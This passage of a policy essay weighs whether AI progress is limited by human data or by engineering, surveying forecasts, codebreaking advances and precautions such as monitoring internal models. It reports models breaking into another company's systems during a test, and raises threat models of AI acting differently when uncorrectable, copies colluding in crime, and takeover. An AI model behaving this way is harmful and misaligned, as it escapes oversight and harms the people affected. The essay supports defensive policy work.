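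Reed thinks AI can learn most work only by doing it in the real economy, so he concludes that AI policy's growing focus on automated research and internal use "may well be misplaced". He notes that AI companies' safety frameworks once tracked whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 and 2025, they shifted towards automated AI research as the main way people could lose control of AI. If Reed is right, the next big advances will depend on customers and workplaces, where governments can see more of what happens.

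Reed also thinks that whoever holds records of real work has far more power than they realise. He says Europe has little chance of building superintelligence itself, but its long history of science and industry has left it with a lot of useful data. AI companies might respond by taking over whole industries, one at a time, to get the data.

The 2023 essay from Understanding AI starts from a similar premise and concludes, reassuringly, that power will stay spread out. It argues that the same chips can work on any problem, but knowing about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. The best AI for designing rockets will therefore come from rocket companies or their partners. A rogue AI trying to build a robot army would also need help from weapons makers, who are unlikely to share what they know.

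Power might not stay spread out for long, though. A rocket company and a chip company could both hire the same AI company, which would then learn from both. A data holder loses most of its bargaining power once it has sold the data. And an army that would never knowingly help a rogue AI might give its knowledge to one it mistakenly trusted.

Some people who worry about AI would be relieved if a shortage of data slowed it down. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast back a few years and compared the feeling to getting "a better prognosis" from a doctor. He later moved the date 11 months closer. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, said, "Thank God we have more time."

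The extra time helps only if people notice problems and act on them. Everyday use shows how an AI system behaves while people can still correct it, but the system may behave differently if they can't. And by the time a problem becomes obvious, thousands of businesses may depend on the system, which would make it expensive to switch off.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They also claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes those last two claims.

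A data limit would also hold back some abilities more than others. AI can practise finding software flaws because a program can check whether an attack works. Judgment about AI safety research is much harder to score. AI could therefore become very good at attacking computers well before it is much help in choosing how to make AI safe.

Internal use can also be dangerous without superintelligence. OpenAI reported that during a July 2026 test, its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that a model it used only internally was responsible for much of the activity. A policy that covered only released models would have missed that model, though Reed could still be right about where superintelligence will come from.

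### If engineering is the limit

A company that needs little outside data can keep improving its AI without releasing it. Suppose it always waits six months before releasing a model. At the old pace of research, outsiders are six months behind. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, they are behind by what used to be a year of progress, and at four times the old pace, by what used to be two years.

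*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, describes several dangers of very fast progress. AI with the wrong goals might overpower humanity. Whoever controls a superintelligent system might use it to seize power, and AI might also help people develop new weapons, such as bioweapons. Secrecy seems especially helpful to someone trying to seize power, because courts, voters and rival companies can't react to a system they don't know about.

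On this view, governments should watch internal models and compute. Compute is practical to watch because large numbers of chips, and the power stations that supply them, are hard to hide. But the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability, since several Claude models advanced the frontier with less compute than outsiders expected. The total compute a company uses for research would be a better guide, although it wouldn't show what the research had found.

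Narayanan considers "closed-loop" self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds. He also welcomes the human bottleneck in research, because it gives people chances to notice problems and intervene.

A rule like this would be hard to write, since companies may automate research gradually, with no obvious point at which it starts to run without people. Companies could also easily comply on paper by having someone approve every step without understanding it. People can be essential to research without overseeing it. A researcher who supplies the best ideas may see almost none of what thousands of AI agents do to carry them out.

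### Many copies of a human-level system

Even if human data stopped AI at the level of the best people, a company could still run many copies of it. Patel says today's AI already works about ten times as fast as people. At that speed, a copy that ran all week would do 1,680 hours of human work, as much as 42 people working 40-hour weeks. A hundred thousand copies would do the work of 4.2 million people.

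*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, suggests that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is more sceptical. He finds that extra agents make work faster but help much less with harder problems, and that the gains shrink quickly and may stop. At OpenAI, researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental evidence than he would like.

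Running more copies of a model helps if each copy has some small chance of solving the problem, but no number of copies will solve a problem that requires an idea the model can't think of.

This makes it doubtful that copies alone could turn human-level AI into superintelligence. But copies could still do harm, because many crimes don't require brilliance. A criminal who wants to defraud a million people, or to find one badly protected computer among 100,000, benefits from nearly every extra copy. In an organisation of 4 million people, some would probably refuse to take part or tell the police, whereas copies of one model might all go along with the crime. Defenders can run copies too, so the outcome depends largely on who has more compute and who starts first.

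### Codebreaking as a narrow danger

AI can also be dangerous by being superhuman in just one field. Codebreaking is a likely candidate because AI can practise it without any human examples, using a program that checks whether a method recovers a secret key.

On December 2, 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of "some cryptography currently in use", but that, in their current assessment, these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The statement uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so it isn't an official finding that superintelligence exists.

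On the same day, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance tells them to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. The NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken those methods. It suggests a larger version of RSA, a long-established method, as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if it thought AI could already break that version. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a mathematician who has worked on cryptography as saying that such a warning was "quite rare".

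Outsiders can't tell how serious the discoveries are. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the government hasn't named the affected methods and that, as he understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy. He distinguishes the discoveries from research that Anthropic published two days earlier on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic said that research had no practical consequences for today's security systems, though it lowered the company's long-term confidence in some lattice methods. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should upgrade quickly anyway.

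Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later, which is one reason to hurry. Under a June executive order, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish upgrading. If an agency sends a file with the old encryption in 2034 and the file must stay secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until 2044. An attack discovered in 2040 would expose the file, and upgrading then would not protect copies that spies had already stored.

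These discoveries are evidence against the idea that a data limit would make AI safe, because AI has affected the security of systems in use even though it still can't do most people's jobs. No one has reported any harm from the discoveries, and the companies told the government about them instead of exploiting them, but a less responsible discoverer might have told no one.

### How much depends on an explosion

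In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he encounters is about whether AI will soon start improving itself explosively, and whether to slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts this is the right discussion. He considers the explosion far from certain, and cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step costs more. When he introduced Naam's essay in October, though, Smith wasn't sure how much such limits mattered while the underlying models were improving so steadily.

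Suppose AI could help design a terrible weapon once it had gained another 40 points on some capability index. That would take two years at 20 points a year, or one year if progress were twice as fast. The difference matters a great deal if a defence takes 18 months to prepare, because it would be ready in the slower case but six months late in the faster one. Smith's doubt still makes sense, since steady progress would eventually reach the same danger.

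The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence but thinks it can support only limited conclusions. He considers the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world soon afterwards. He thinks a responsible sceptic can argue that each step will be slower or smaller than believers expect. The strongest sceptical arguments don't show that AI is heading in a different direction, and he knows of none that rules out the faster forecast. Sceptics therefore have to allow for it when they help make collective decisions.

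Williams also points out that sceptical forecasters have made some large mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. One bad forecast doesn't show that the next will be wrong in the same direction, but it is a reason not to rely solely on a forecast of slow progress for protection.

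Reed's argument fits Williams's description of responsible scepticism, because it concerns how and when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who accepts it has reason to expect more time, but not to conclude that preparation is unnecessary.

### Precautions that suit both views

Several precautions would be useful whichever view is right, though for different reasons.

| Precaution | Why it helps if human data is the limit | Why it helps if engineering is the limit |
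|---|---|---|
| Upgrade encryption and fix software flaws | AI can still become superhuman at attacks that a program can check | New kinds of attack may arrive with little notice |
| Secure and monitor models before companies use them internally | A model that can't do most jobs can still break into computers | The most dangerous models may never be released |
| Report serious incidents and dangerous discoveries to the government | Problems in one industry can warn the next | Outsiders may have no other way to learn what a company has built |
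| Make sure people can stop AI systems | Businesses will rely on AI in more and more places | Progress may be too fast to correct mistakes afterwards |

The research organisation RAND recommends a similar approach for the United States, which it calls "Freedom of Action" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND argues that because nobody knows which path AI will take, the government should pay now to keep its options open. Its proposals include better information about who has how much compute, technology for checking that countries keep any agreements they make, and emergency plans.

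Even people who reject the idea of superintelligence can support some of these measures. Newport blames the harms he sees on reckless experiments by companies chasing superintelligence. He wants these companies to follow common-sense safety procedures and focus on useful products.

The two views differ more over expensive measures. If engineering is the constraint, limits on research compute could prevent a dangerous acceleration. If human data is the constraint, those limits would cost a lot and prevent much less, and rules about who may record people's work and sell the recordings would matter more. Governments could prepare to limit research compute without doing so yet, by working out how to measure it and how to check companies' reports. That preparation could take years, so a government that waited for proof of a fast acceleration might have no way to enforce a limit when it needed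 one.
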